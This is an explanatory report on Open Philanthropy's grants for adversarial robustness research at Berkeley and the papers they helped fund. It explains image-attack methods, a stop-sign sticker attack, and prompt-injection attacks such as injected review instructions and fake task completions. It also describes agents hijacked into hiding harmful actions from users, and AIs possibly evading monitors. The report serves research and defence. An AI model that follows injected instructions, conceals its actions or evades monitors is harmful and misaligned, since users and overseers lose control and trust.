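# Open Philanthropy's 2021 grants to Dawn Song and David Wagner at UC Berkeley for adversarial robustness research

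## What did Open Philanthropy fund at Berkeley, and who received it?

In early 2021 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, recommended two grants to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on adversarial robustness. A machine-learning model is adversarially robust if it stays correct on inputs an attacker has chosen to make it fail. One grant supported Dawn Song's research and the other supported David Wagner's. Both are computer science professors at Berkeley with a background in computer security. The grants were $330,000 each over three years, or $660,000 in total.

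Open Philanthropy published very little about either grant. It described Song's in a single sentence with the amount, term, recipient and purpose, which was research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". It used the same sentence for Wagner's grant, with the name changed. Both grants belong to its programme on potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence, and Catherine Olsson and Daniel Dewey investigated both. A grant investigator is the staff member who examines a proposed grant and makes the case for it to senior colleagues.

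Olsson and Dewey did not write the published sentence. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, communications staff normally drafted the text, the investigator approved it, and the grantee sometimes suggested corrections. Berkeley staff reviewed both pages. Several parties therefore accepted the wording of the clause about AI safety, and Olsson and Dewey may have made a much fuller argument internally.

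Copies of the grants database date both awards to February 2021. Open Philanthropy's list of Berkeley grants is consistent with that date, since it places the two next to a 2021 grant of $11,955,246 to the university's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. A three-year period starting in February 2021 would end in February 2024, though the work may have run a few months longer because universities tend to receive their money slowly.

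### Who recommended and who paid

Open Philanthropy used the word "recommended" literally. It explained that the company that employed most of its staff generally did not pay grants itself. Once staff had conditionally approved a grant, they sent a formal recommendation to an outside funding partner, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the Good Ventures Foundation, which ran its own legal checks and made the final decision. Of roughly 200 grants that staff conditionally approved in 2016, over 98% went ahead, and Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* now gives a figure above 99.5%.

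Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that for most of its history the organisation worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". The $660,000 therefore probably came from Good Ventures, although the two grant pages do not name the partner that paid. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* supports this inference, as it describes a $320,000 grant from August 2021 in almost the same words. The donors also have a say in recommending grants, since Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Tuna as chair, and Moskovitz as a member, of the board that governs the company whose staff recommend them.

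Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) tied the change to its growing work for donors other than Good Ventures. The grants predate the change, so papers from those years would use the old name. The organisation also replaced its single grants database with a separate one for each fund. In mid-2025 it stopped writing summary pages for most grants, though its *Our Process for Publishing Grants* still links to the old ones.

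### What adversarial examples are

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, places such attacks within robustness research, which studies systems that seem to work well in general but fail in certain circumstances. The field also covers data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the training data instead of the input.

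Most of the research uses image classifiers, and the basic attack is easiest to see there. A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the true label a low probability. Training adjusts the model's weights to bring the loss down. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to push the loss up. Write x for the image, y for its true label, θ for the weights and δ for the change to the image. The attacker's problem is then:

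maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The limit ε matters because without it the task is trivial. An attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and a model that answered "dog" would be right.

A common choice for ε is 8/255. Digital images usually store each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the full range, so 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. People barely notice this, but the attacker can change every number at once, and even an image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them.

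That is also the usual explanation of why such small changes do so much damage. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who raises every value by ε where the weight is positive, and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative, shifts the total by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. With 3,072 values and an ε of 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the size of an average weight, although no pixel has changed much. Real networks are not linear, but Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy argued in 2014 that they behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

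For a real network the attacker works in steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each value whether raising or lowering it increases the loss.
2. Move every value a small step in the harmful direction.
3. Pull back any value that has gone past the limit.
4. Repeat, often ten times or more.

This method, called projected gradient descent, assumes that the attacker can see the model's weights. Other attackers can only query the model and read its answers, and still others cannot alter the digital image but can put something in front of the camera. A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and what the attacker may change. A robustness figure is close to meaningless without one, since a model that withstands changes of 8/255 per pixel may still fail when someone rotates the picture slightly.

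The best-known defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples. For each batch of images, the procedure runs the attack above against the current weights, then updates them so that the model labels the attacked images correctly. The goal is to find the θ that minimises the attacker's maximum, averaged over the training data. With a seven-step attack, each update needs about eight forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

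It also lowers accuracy. Aleksander Madry and colleagues reported the standard early result in 2017, using a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Clean accuracy is the share of images the model classifies correctly without an attack, and adversarial accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
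|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The defence lowered accuracy on normal images by about eight points, and the model still failed on more than half of the attacked ones. Even the 45.8% figure is optimistic in one respect, because it measures accuracy against one particular attack, and a better attack can only lower it.

### Song and Wagner before the grants

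Wagner was known in this field for finding those better attacks. In 2017 he and Nicholas Carlini, then his doctoral student, tested defensive distillation, a training method that had appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their new attacks succeeded every time, with or without the defence. The following year, they and Anish Athalye, then at MIT, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of the nine seemed strong because of what the three researchers called obfuscated gradients. These defences scrambled the signal that an attacker follows, for instance by adding randomness or a processing step with no useful gradient, so the standard attack failed even though harmful inputs still existed. The researchers wrote a separate attack for each defence, in some cases by substituting a smooth approximation for the step that blocked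 the gradient, and broke six of the seven completely and one in part.

An attack designed with knowledge of how a particular defence works is called an adaptive attack. After 2018 it became hard to publish a defence without testing it against one.

Song had helped show that adversarial examples work in the physical world. In 2018 she and colleagues at several universities, with Kevin Eykholt as first author, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and made a road-sign classifier label it as a speed limit sign. A car's camera records a sign from changing distances and angles and in changing light, so a pattern that depends on exact pixel values is useless. The group instead optimised one pattern over many views of the sign and restricted it to patches that could pass for graffiti. The classifier misclassified the sign in all of the stationary test images and in 84.8% of the video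 frames filmed from a moving car. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves, and did not test the system of any car on sale.

Song and Wagner finished this work about three years before the grants, so the grants did not fund it. The work is probably a reason Open Philanthropy chose them, though this is an inference, since the published sentences don't explain the choice. Anyone looking in 2021 for academics who had shaped the study of adversarial examples would have quickly found them both.

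### How to link a paper to a grant

The grant pages list no papers, students or budget. Open Philanthropy had sometimes published more detail. For an earlier Berkeley grant, its *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (October 2017) gives the planned topic, the number of graduate students (four), the share of time that project's two professors would spend on it (about 20% each) and a project narrative they wrote. That project cost $1,450,016 over four years, or roughly $90,000 a year per student, including the professors' time. Song and Wagner each had $110,000 a year, which would support slightly more than one student each at the 2017 rate. This is only a rough guide to how much research to expect.

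There may be no final report, either. Coefficient Giving does not ask grantees for formal written reports by default. Instead, its investigators check in periodically, commonly every six months, by phone or with a form. This is current practice, and the rules in 2021 may have differed.

The remaining evidence is in the papers' own acknowledgements. A paper counts as having acknowledged support if it lists Open Philanthropy as a funder and Song or Wagner is one of its authors. Open Philanthropy's money helped produce such a paper, but the acknowledgement doesn't show whether the grant paid for most of the work or for a few months of one student's salary, because university research groups pool their money. A student may live on a fellowship one year and a grant the next, while a third budget covers computing, and the paper lists all the funders. This test also misses some papers, since authors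 sometimes leave funders out.

Acknowledgements in papers rarely identify the specific grant, which makes it hard to attribute work from Berkeley, where Open Philanthropy supported several people on related subjects. Open Philanthropy recommended $87,829 for postdoctoral research by Aditi Raghunathan, with the same stated purpose as the grants to Song and Wagner. A larger grant, of $1,111,000 over three years, went to work led by Jacob Steinhardt, and Open Philanthropy expected him to fund students working on robustness, among other topics. If Wagner and one of Steinhardt's students wrote a paper together that acknowledged Open Philanthropy, the support could have come from either Wagner's grant or Steinhardt's.

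For Song, a paper's date also needs checking. In June 2025, more than a year after the robustness grant should have ended, Open Philanthropy recommended another $3,390,000 for a project she leads. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* describes its purpose as testing how well language models can carry out cyberattacks. This grant is ten times the size of the 2021 one, and it is the more likely source of support for any paper by Song from late 2025 or 2026 that thanks the funder.

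## Why would a funder worried about AI risk pay for this research?

Open Philanthropy did not explain on the grant pages how robustness research would improve AI safety. Its fullest explanation is on the page for a $100,000 gift in 2018 for machine learning security research by the Stanford professor Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr. Daniel Dewey, later one of the two investigators of the Berkeley grants, investigated that gift. Open Philanthropy wrote that this kind of research probes the worst-case performance of learned models, and considered it a promising way to ensure models are "doing the right thing" in a way that generalises. It also hoped that more funding would move the field in a direction it favoured, and called the gift "a small nudge in that direction".

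Open Philanthropy's explanation of a smaller contract offers another hint. When it reimbursed Jacob Steinhardt and three colleagues $2,351 for technology costs, it wrote that their study of unforeseen attacks would speed up progress in "adversarial, worst-case robustness".

Catherine Olsson, the other investigator, explained her view on a podcast before she became a grantmaker, in Wiblin and Harris's *PhD or programming?* (2018). She was then an engineer on Ian Goodfellow's team at Google Brain. She said that adversarial examples are evidence that current systems do not learn the concepts people hope they will. If powerful systems turn out to be anything like today's, she argued, researchers will have to fix this first. By July 2020 she was at Open Philanthropy. According to a profile by her old school, Collins's *Catherine Olsson '08* (2020), she was concerned about whether people could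 still stop the damage if AI systems ran important business or policy processes and one committed fully to a bad mistake.

### The argument, step by step

Together, these statements form an argument that Open Philanthropy never published in this form. A safe system must behave well both on average and on its worst inputs. Adversarial examples show that ordinary training does not achieve this. Researchers can study the problem in image classifiers, where they can measure progress.

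Worst-case inputs matter partly because tests can easily miss a rare failure that is likely to occur in wide use. Suppose a system makes a disastrous choice on one input in a million. A test on 10,000 random inputs would miss the problem 99% of the time, but over a million uses, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. An attacker could also search for the bad input instead of waiting for it to come up. Rare errors matter less when the stakes are low, as in an app that sorts holiday photos. No system is right on every input, and camouflage fools people too, so it only makes sense to require that a system avoid disasters rather than every error.

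Madry's ordinarily trained model got almost every image wrong under attack, but it is less clear what this implies for a system that nobody is attacking. One answer is that training can have a similar effect to an attack. Developers often train an AI system to score well on a learned measure of what people want, and the training tends to find cases where that measure is wrong. Daniel Ziegler, an OpenAI engineer who appeared on the podcast with Olsson, listed "optimization pressure from other parts of the system" alongside adversarial examples as something a safe system must withstand. This is probably the best link between robustness research and Open Philanthropy's concern about AI systems with the wrong goals.

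Olsson called fooling image classifiers with tiny pixel changes a valuable "toy problem" for sharpening the field's concepts. A photograph has an agreed label, the limit on how much an attacker may change it is an exact number, and anyone with the model can rerun the attack. With a language model, someone often has to judge whether an answer was harmful.

Even so, researchers often measured robustness badly. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, a paper from Wieland Brendel's group at Tübingen, introduced a check that modified each defended network so that a correct attack was bound to succeed, then ran the attack that the defence's inventors had used. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this check. This result also supports the choice of test case, because it would be hard to expose weak evaluations so clearly in a messier setting.

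### Unrealistic attackers

One prominent criticism came from people close to Olsson. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and two colleagues argued that most papers on defences studied "abstract, toy games" with no connection to a specific security concern.

Gilmer and colleagues gave the example of someone who illegally streams a boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. That person can crop the video, add a large border or film a television screen, because viewers who want to see the fight will put up with it. The pirate does not have to keep each pixel within 8/255 of the original. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by their real constraints. Some must make changes that nobody can notice, others need only preserve the content, avoid suspicion or keep malware working, and some face no constraint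 at all.

Olsson largely agreed. She said in the same year that the small-changes threat model was not particularly realistic and that the field would need to move on to a better one. She defended the research on the grounds that it taught something about how models learn. Gilmer and colleagues aimed their criticism at papers that claimed a security benefit and exempted work with other motives, such as understanding generalisation. Dewey's stated reason was also about generalisation, so the criticism mostly does not apply to it. The criticism still suggests that a funder should care which threat model its grantees use, and the published sentences about the 2021 grants include no conditions on that.

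### Robustness and goals

Research on making image classifiers robust, using stop signs and small photographs, may also reveal little about whether an AI system has the right objective. Ziegler divided safety into giving a system the right objective and getting it to pursue that objective robustly. He said his team at OpenAI had so far focused more on the first.

Open Philanthropy later moved some way towards this view. In its *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to a call for technical safety proposals, it asked for cases in which a model competently pursues a forbidden goal. It did not want cases of a model making a mistake, because it expected incompetent failures to fade as developers build more capable models. A classifier that misreads a stop sign has made this kind of mistake.

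The usual reply is that lessons from this research also apply to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argued that two newer threats, jailbreaks and prompt injection, are instances of "the exact same" problems that researchers had studied for a decade. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its developer's rules. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or web page. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences with adaptive attacks and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Wagner, Carlini and Athalye had found the same weakness in image defences in 2018.

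This reply works better for testing than for defence, because adaptive attacks have transferred well from images to language but adversarial training has not. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that adversarial training in language models "generalizes poorly and degrades general capabilities".

### Did the field need the money?

By 2018 robustness was already a crowded subject. Gilmer and colleagues cited 70 papers in what they called a "torrent" of work on restricted changes to inputs, and Olsson said many researchers were "turning that crank". Two more grants to established professors would not noticeably increase the volume of research. Dewey's idea of a nudge is a partial answer to this objection, because a nudge is meant to change a field's direction rather than its size. Judging that answer requires looking at who received the money.

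Besides the grants to Song and Wagner, Open Philanthropy recommended at least ten robustness awards in 2021, most of them in almost identical words. The entry for Shibani Santurkar comes from Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)*, which reproduces the funder's text.

| Recipient | University | Career stage | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
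| Aleksander Madry | MIT | Professor | $1,430,000 | 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | Early career | $730,000 | 2021 | Good Ventures |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | Early career | $590,000 | 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | Early career | $330,792 | 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | Early career | $330,792 | August 2021 | Longterm Wiki |
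| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | Professor | $330,000 | 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | Early career | $320,000 | August 2021 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | Professor | $300,000 | 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie | Santa Cruz | Early career | $265,000 | January 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Berkeley | Postdoctoral | $87,829 | August 2021 | Open Philanthropy |

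The twelve awards, including Song's and Wagner's, total about $5.4 million. Madry received more than a quarter of that, and Song and Wagner together received about 12%. Olsson investigated at least nine of the twelve, alone or with a colleague, so the Berkeley grants look like part of a single programme.

About half the money went to seven early-career researchers. This fits the idea of a nudge, since a researcher who is still choosing a subject is easier to influence than a professor with an established lab. The argument is weaker for Song and Wagner. Open Philanthropy may have aimed their grants at their students, but it did not say so.

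Open Philanthropy later renewed at least two of the awards. Xie's laboratory received $114,000 in January 2023, intended for two graduate students, according to Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)*. After Raghunathan became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, Open Philanthropy supported her work on adversarial examples there with $343,235 over three years, almost four times her first award. In early 2023 it also recommended $575,000 for robustness research under Matthias Bethge at Tübingen, who was not among the twelve.

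### What the funder wanted by 2025

Open Philanthropy later made the same argument about worst cases with a different test case. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), it planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months on 21 research areas. The first group of areas was adversarial machine learning, in which one team tries to make a system follow its safety rules and another looks for inputs that make it break them. Open Philanthropy said this kind of testing was necessary for a low probability of catastrophic failure. None of the 21 summaries mentions image classifiers.

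Alternatives to adversarial training were among the areas Open Philanthropy most wanted to fund. One example is latent adversarial training, which adapts the method used on images by applying the attacker's change δ to the model's hidden activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, instead of to the input. Developers can then train against a bad behaviour without first finding the text that triggers it. Existing versions confine δ to a small region around known activations, but Open Philanthropy pointed out that the inputs behind rare, egregious behaviour may produce activations well outside that region. It had also made a $45,000 grant for a project applying the approach to language models, led by Stephen Casper.

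In its 2025 guide, Open Philanthropy also ranked safety above security, meaning that it cared more about harmful behaviour that arises by accident than about behaviour that an attacker provokes. It was less interested in rules that appear only in a prompt. Those rules are the usual subject of prompt injection research, which Wagner's group had by then taken up. Open Philanthropy still funded some work on attacks. Tramèr, the student whose work Dewey had supported in 2018, was by now a professor at ETH Zürich. His project on whether AI agents can break published defences received $130,000 in September 2024, according to Good Ventures' *ETH Zürich — LLM Adversarial Attacks Benchmark*. Good Ventures also lists a further $20,000 for work on generating prompt injections automatically.

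Tramèr's career is the best example of the gift influencing research as intended, although he might well have done the same work without it. Other funders now support him too. Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* describes CaMeL, a system that he and collaborators built to control how agents read and act on data.

### Do deployed models withstand attack?

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) still called adversarial examples a "foundational and unsolved problem". The threat is also much more practical than in 2018, because companies now let AI agents read email, browse the web and edit code. An attacker who can plant text in any of these places may be able to redirect the agent.

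*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which had Kolter, one of the 2021 grantees, as a senior author, reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which real attackers often can't. More capable models were only slightly more robust, which is a reason to fund robustness research separately rather than wait for general progress in AI to solve the problem.

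A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 tries. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a graphical interface, attackers had broken through 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

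Newer models resist attacks better. Anthropic reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's score for GPT-6 Sol against injections in outside content was 97.13%, so the model failed about one time in 35 (Cross 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

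Outside attackers, however, keep breaking AI systems. Constantin's *AI agent security* (July 2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* lists successful attacks on models from every major provider, including Gemini 4, though PromptArmor is a security vendor with an interest in such results. More training data does not necessarily help. Zorz's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may just repeat the same one.

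Some of the best protection currently comes from outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an AI attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets, but ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The test favours this kind of filter, because code can search for a known secret much more easily than it can recognise a harmful decision.

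In its 2025 call for alternatives to adversarial training, Open Philanthropy excluded solutions that rely on monitors and asked instead for models that never try to break the rules. It reasoned that monitors have their own flaws, and that human attackers or the AI system itself might learn to evade them.

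## What did David Wagner's group produce with the support?

At least four papers from Wagner's group, dated 2022 to 2024, list Open Philanthropy as a funder. Chawin Sitawarin, then Wagner's doctoral student, worked on all of them. One showed that a promising defence for image classifiers was weak, and another proposed a classifier that first finds an object's parts. The third proposed a way to defend image classifiers against attackers who cannot see the model, and the fourth was about prompt injection in language models.

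### Random transformations

Some defences alter each image at random before classifying it. They make several copies, apply a random sequence of changes to each, such as rotation, blur or JPEG compression, and average the network's predictions. An attacker cannot know in advance which changes will be applied. In 2019 Edward Raff and colleagues reported that their version, Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), raised accuracy under attack 24-fold over earlier defences.

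Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that the original test had been too weak. Defense steps like JPEG compression give an attacker no useful gradient. To get around this, Raff's team used a method from Wagner's 2018 attacks with Carlini and Athalye. They trained a small network to imitate each step and followed the imitation's gradient instead.

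The imitations were poor. Each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, in images 224 pixels wide, so the imitations could not reproduce a crop, which moves pixels much further. The transformations also run in sequence, so one bad imitation could make the whole gradient inaccurate.

BaRT's inventors could not release their code, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence and attacked it with different gradients. They used Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten categories, and let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 16/255.

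| Gradient the attacker used | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imitations for most transformations | 52.3% |
| Every transformation treated as if it did nothing | 36.5% |
| Exact gradient where one exists, imitations elsewhere | 25.2% |

The imitations were worse than ignoring the transformations altogether.

Even an exact gradient is noisy here because it depends on which transformations the program randomly draws. The standard attack draws several sets of transformations and averages their gradients. In well-behaved problems, the attacker's error after T steps shrinks roughly as 1/T + σ/√T, where σ measures the noise. Once the second term dominates, halving the error takes four times as many steps.

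The new attack reduced this noise. It averaged the network's raw scores over the random draws, then maximised the gap between the highest-scoring wrong category and the right one. It also gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, which are shortcuts that carry information past a layer unchanged. Finally, it used momentum, which keeps an attack moving in directions that were consistent across earlier steps.

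To make the test fair, the researchers first tuned a random-transformation defence to be as robust as they could make it, using only transformations with exact gradients.

| Attack | Accuracy on Imagenette (16/255) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Standard attack | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| New attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

On Imagenette, a defence that had looked strong turned out to give almost no protection. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, because the standard attack had already exposed most of the weakness. AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks, was the least effective on both datasets. It usually stops as soon as the model makes one mistake, but a randomised model may classify the same image correctly the next time it runs.

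Adversarial training raised the defence's adversarial accuracy on Imagenette only to 8.7%, while Madry's method without any random transformations reached 37.1%. The new attack needs more than 1,000 steps to reach full strength, but the researchers ran only 50 during training, so they trained the model on weak examples.

### Recognising an object by its parts

An ordinary classifier learns from one label per image, such as "dog", and may rely on textures that an attacker can easily change. In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2023) added labels that mark an object's parts pixel by pixel.

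Their model has two stages. The first assigns every pixel to a part or to the background. The second is a tiny classifier that names the object from this map alone, without access to the image. One version shrinks the map to a 4 by 4 grid for each part. Another reduces each part to five numbers, which record how confident the model is that the part is there, where it is and how far it extends. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

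L = (1 − c) · L(object) + c · L(parts)

The weight c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the part labels count. The researchers combined this with adversarial training at 8/255 and compared the result with ResNet-50, a standard image network of almost the same size. They also ran an ablation, training the same part-based network without the part labels to see what the labels contribute. The table gives results on Part-ImageNet, a set of photographs with labelled parts.

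| Model | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Part-based (grid), without part labels | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Part-based (grid), with part labels | 85.6% | 39.4% |

The part labels raised clean accuracy by 8.7 points but did not improve adversarial accuracy. The small gain in robustness came from the network's design.

The paper's title has better support from the results with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that lets researchers choose how much clean accuracy to give up. With both models at about 91% clean accuracy, the five-number version scored 24.1% under attack and ResNet-50 scored 7.7%. The ablation does not cover this setting, so it does not show how much of the 16-point gap comes from the labels.

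Another result relates more closely to Daniel Dewey's hope that robustness research would help models generalise. The researchers trained both kinds of model without any attacks, then tested them on objects pasted onto backgrounds from other categories. The part-based models classified 65.1% correctly, compared with 58.6% for ResNet-50. The main drawback of the part-based approach is that someone has to label the parts, although a separate model could generate 90% of those labels with little loss of accuracy.

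The researchers also thanked Jacob Steinhardt and Hofvarpnir Studios for lending them computers. Open Philanthropy had funded these too, with $1,443,540 over three years starting in March 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios* (2022). Open Philanthropy said the cluster was for Steinhardt's lab and that researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence would also use it. The part-based paper therefore probably drew on at least two Open Philanthropy grants.

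### Stickers on road signs

Wagner's group also studied sticker attacks like the one Song and her colleagues had demonstrated on a stop sign. Photographing stickers on real signs is slow, so many researchers paste them onto images digitally and ignore the lighting and camera angle. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built a more realistic test from 14,651 signs in street photographs. For each sign, they worked out how to draw a sticker with the right perspective, brightness and contrast.

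Attacks were much weaker under these conditions. Against one undefended detector, a 10-by-10-inch sticker succeeded on 73.1% of synthetic signs but only 39.2% of signs in real photographs. Adversarial training lowered these rates to 43.9% and 5.1%. Two larger stickers, each 10 by 20 inches, still defeated the undefended detector on 82.0% of the real signs. Earlier stop-sign attacks had used stickers of about this size.

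The attacker in these tests knew the detector's weights but had to use one sticker design for every sign of a given type. When Hingun and colleagues allowed a separate design for each sign, the attacker's success rate against the defended detector rose from 5.1% to 16.0%. They tentatively concluded that adversarial training works here.

*REAP* (2023) has no documented link to Open Philanthropy. Neither the preprint nor the version published at ICCV, a computer vision conference, has acknowledgements after the conclusion, where they normally appear. Sitawarin and Wagner wrote the paper during the grant period, so the grant may still have paid for some of their time.

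### Attacks borrowed from public models

In *PubDef* (2023), Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues accepted Gilmer and colleagues' criticism that researchers defended against unrealistic attackers. Most earlier work assumed the attacker could see the model's weights. *PubDef* argued that defending against such a powerful attacker reduced accuracy on unmodified inputs so much that nobody would want the resulting model.

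The researchers proposed a weaker attacker, who downloads a public model built for the same task, creates an adversarial example against it and hopes that the example also fools the target. This often works, because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. The attacker cannot train a new model or send the target a long series of queries. They left defense against query attacks to other security measures, such as monitoring and limits on use.

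PubDef is a form of adversarial training in which the attacks come from public models. The developer can generate them once, before training, instead of at every step. The researchers trained on only three or four public models, chosen because they had been trained differently. They then tested PubDef against 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 attack methods, and counted only the most damaging combination.

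On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, PubDef's accuracy was 78.6% on clean images and 63.0% under attack. The best adversarially trained model of the same design scored 63.0% and 36.2%. An undefended model scored 80.4% on clean images, less than two points above PubDef, but zero under attack.

The protection disappears if the attacker breaks the assumptions. Sitawarin and colleagues reported that accuracy fell to zero when the attacker could see the weights. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who could send 1,000 queries cut accuracy from 96.1% to 8.8%. Adding random noise to the input raised accuracy under that attack to 79.8%, but lowered accuracy on clean images to 88.9%.

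This makes PubDef useful to a company that can keep its model secret, but a weaker fit for Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding robustness research. If an AI system's own training searches out flaws, it can find ones that public models don't share.

### From images to prompt injection

In 2023 the group also began publishing on language models. Suppose a shop asks a model to summarise customer reviews, and one review contains an instruction to ignore the others and call the product terrible. AIhub's *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)* (2025), an explainer on two of the group's defences, gives two reasons why a model might follow that instruction. The shop's request and the reviews reach the model as one piece of text, and nothing marks which part to trust. Models also learn in training to follow instructions wherever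 they appear.

For its first defence, Jatmo, the group took a base model, which has not learned to follow instructions, and trained it on examples of a single task, so a hijacker has little to exploit. In the group's tests, the attack success rate fell from 87% to nearly zero. However, a developer needs a separate model for every task. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) later reported that Jatmo remained vulnerable to some injections, including commands in other languages and subtle instructions placed late in the prompt.

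Sizhe Chen, Julien Piet, Sitawarin and Wagner then developed a defence for general-purpose models, *StruQ* (2024). Its software puts reserved markers around the developer's instruction and the outside text, and deletes any copies of those markers from the outside text so that an attacker cannot fake them. The researchers also added stray instructions to the outside text in up to half of their training examples, and trained the model to follow only the developer's instruction.

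StruQ stopped most handwritten attacks. One of the strongest inserts a fake reply followed by a new instruction, so that the original task appears finished. StruQ cut this attack's success rate against the language model Llama-7B from 96% to zero without lowering the quality of ordinary answers.

Automated attacks were harder to stop. StruQ cut the success rate from 97% to 9% when a second language model wrote the injections, but only from 97% to 58% against Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which uses the model's gradients to choose text much as an image attack uses them to change pixels. StruQ also does not suit ordinary chatbots, because users are unlikely to mark which parts of their messages are instructions and which are data.

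The next defence, *SecAlign* (2024), which Chen and Wagner developed with four co-authors, changed the training. Each example contains an injected instruction and two answers. The wanted answer responds to the developer's request and the unwanted one obeys the injection. Training minimises:

−log σ(r(wanted) − r(unwanted))

Here r measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely an answer is than under the original model, and σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the wanted answer. The method resembles adversarial training, except that the researchers prepared simple attacks in advance, because gradient-based attacks on text are too slow to run throughout training.

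The table shows the highest success rate of any automated attack on two models.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

In these tests, the attacker always tried to make the answer begin with "Hacked". On a broader benchmark with about 9,100 different injected tasks, a simple handwritten attack still worked against the SecAlign version of the Llama model up to 11.0% of the time.

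Chen, Wagner and two co-authors later developed Meta SecAlign, a language model with this kind of protection built in. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including Sitawarin, used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 defences, among them StruQ and Meta SecAlign. Wagner had previously exposed the same problem in other people's defences.

### Funders and researchers

Open Philanthropy was one of several funders of each acknowledged paper.

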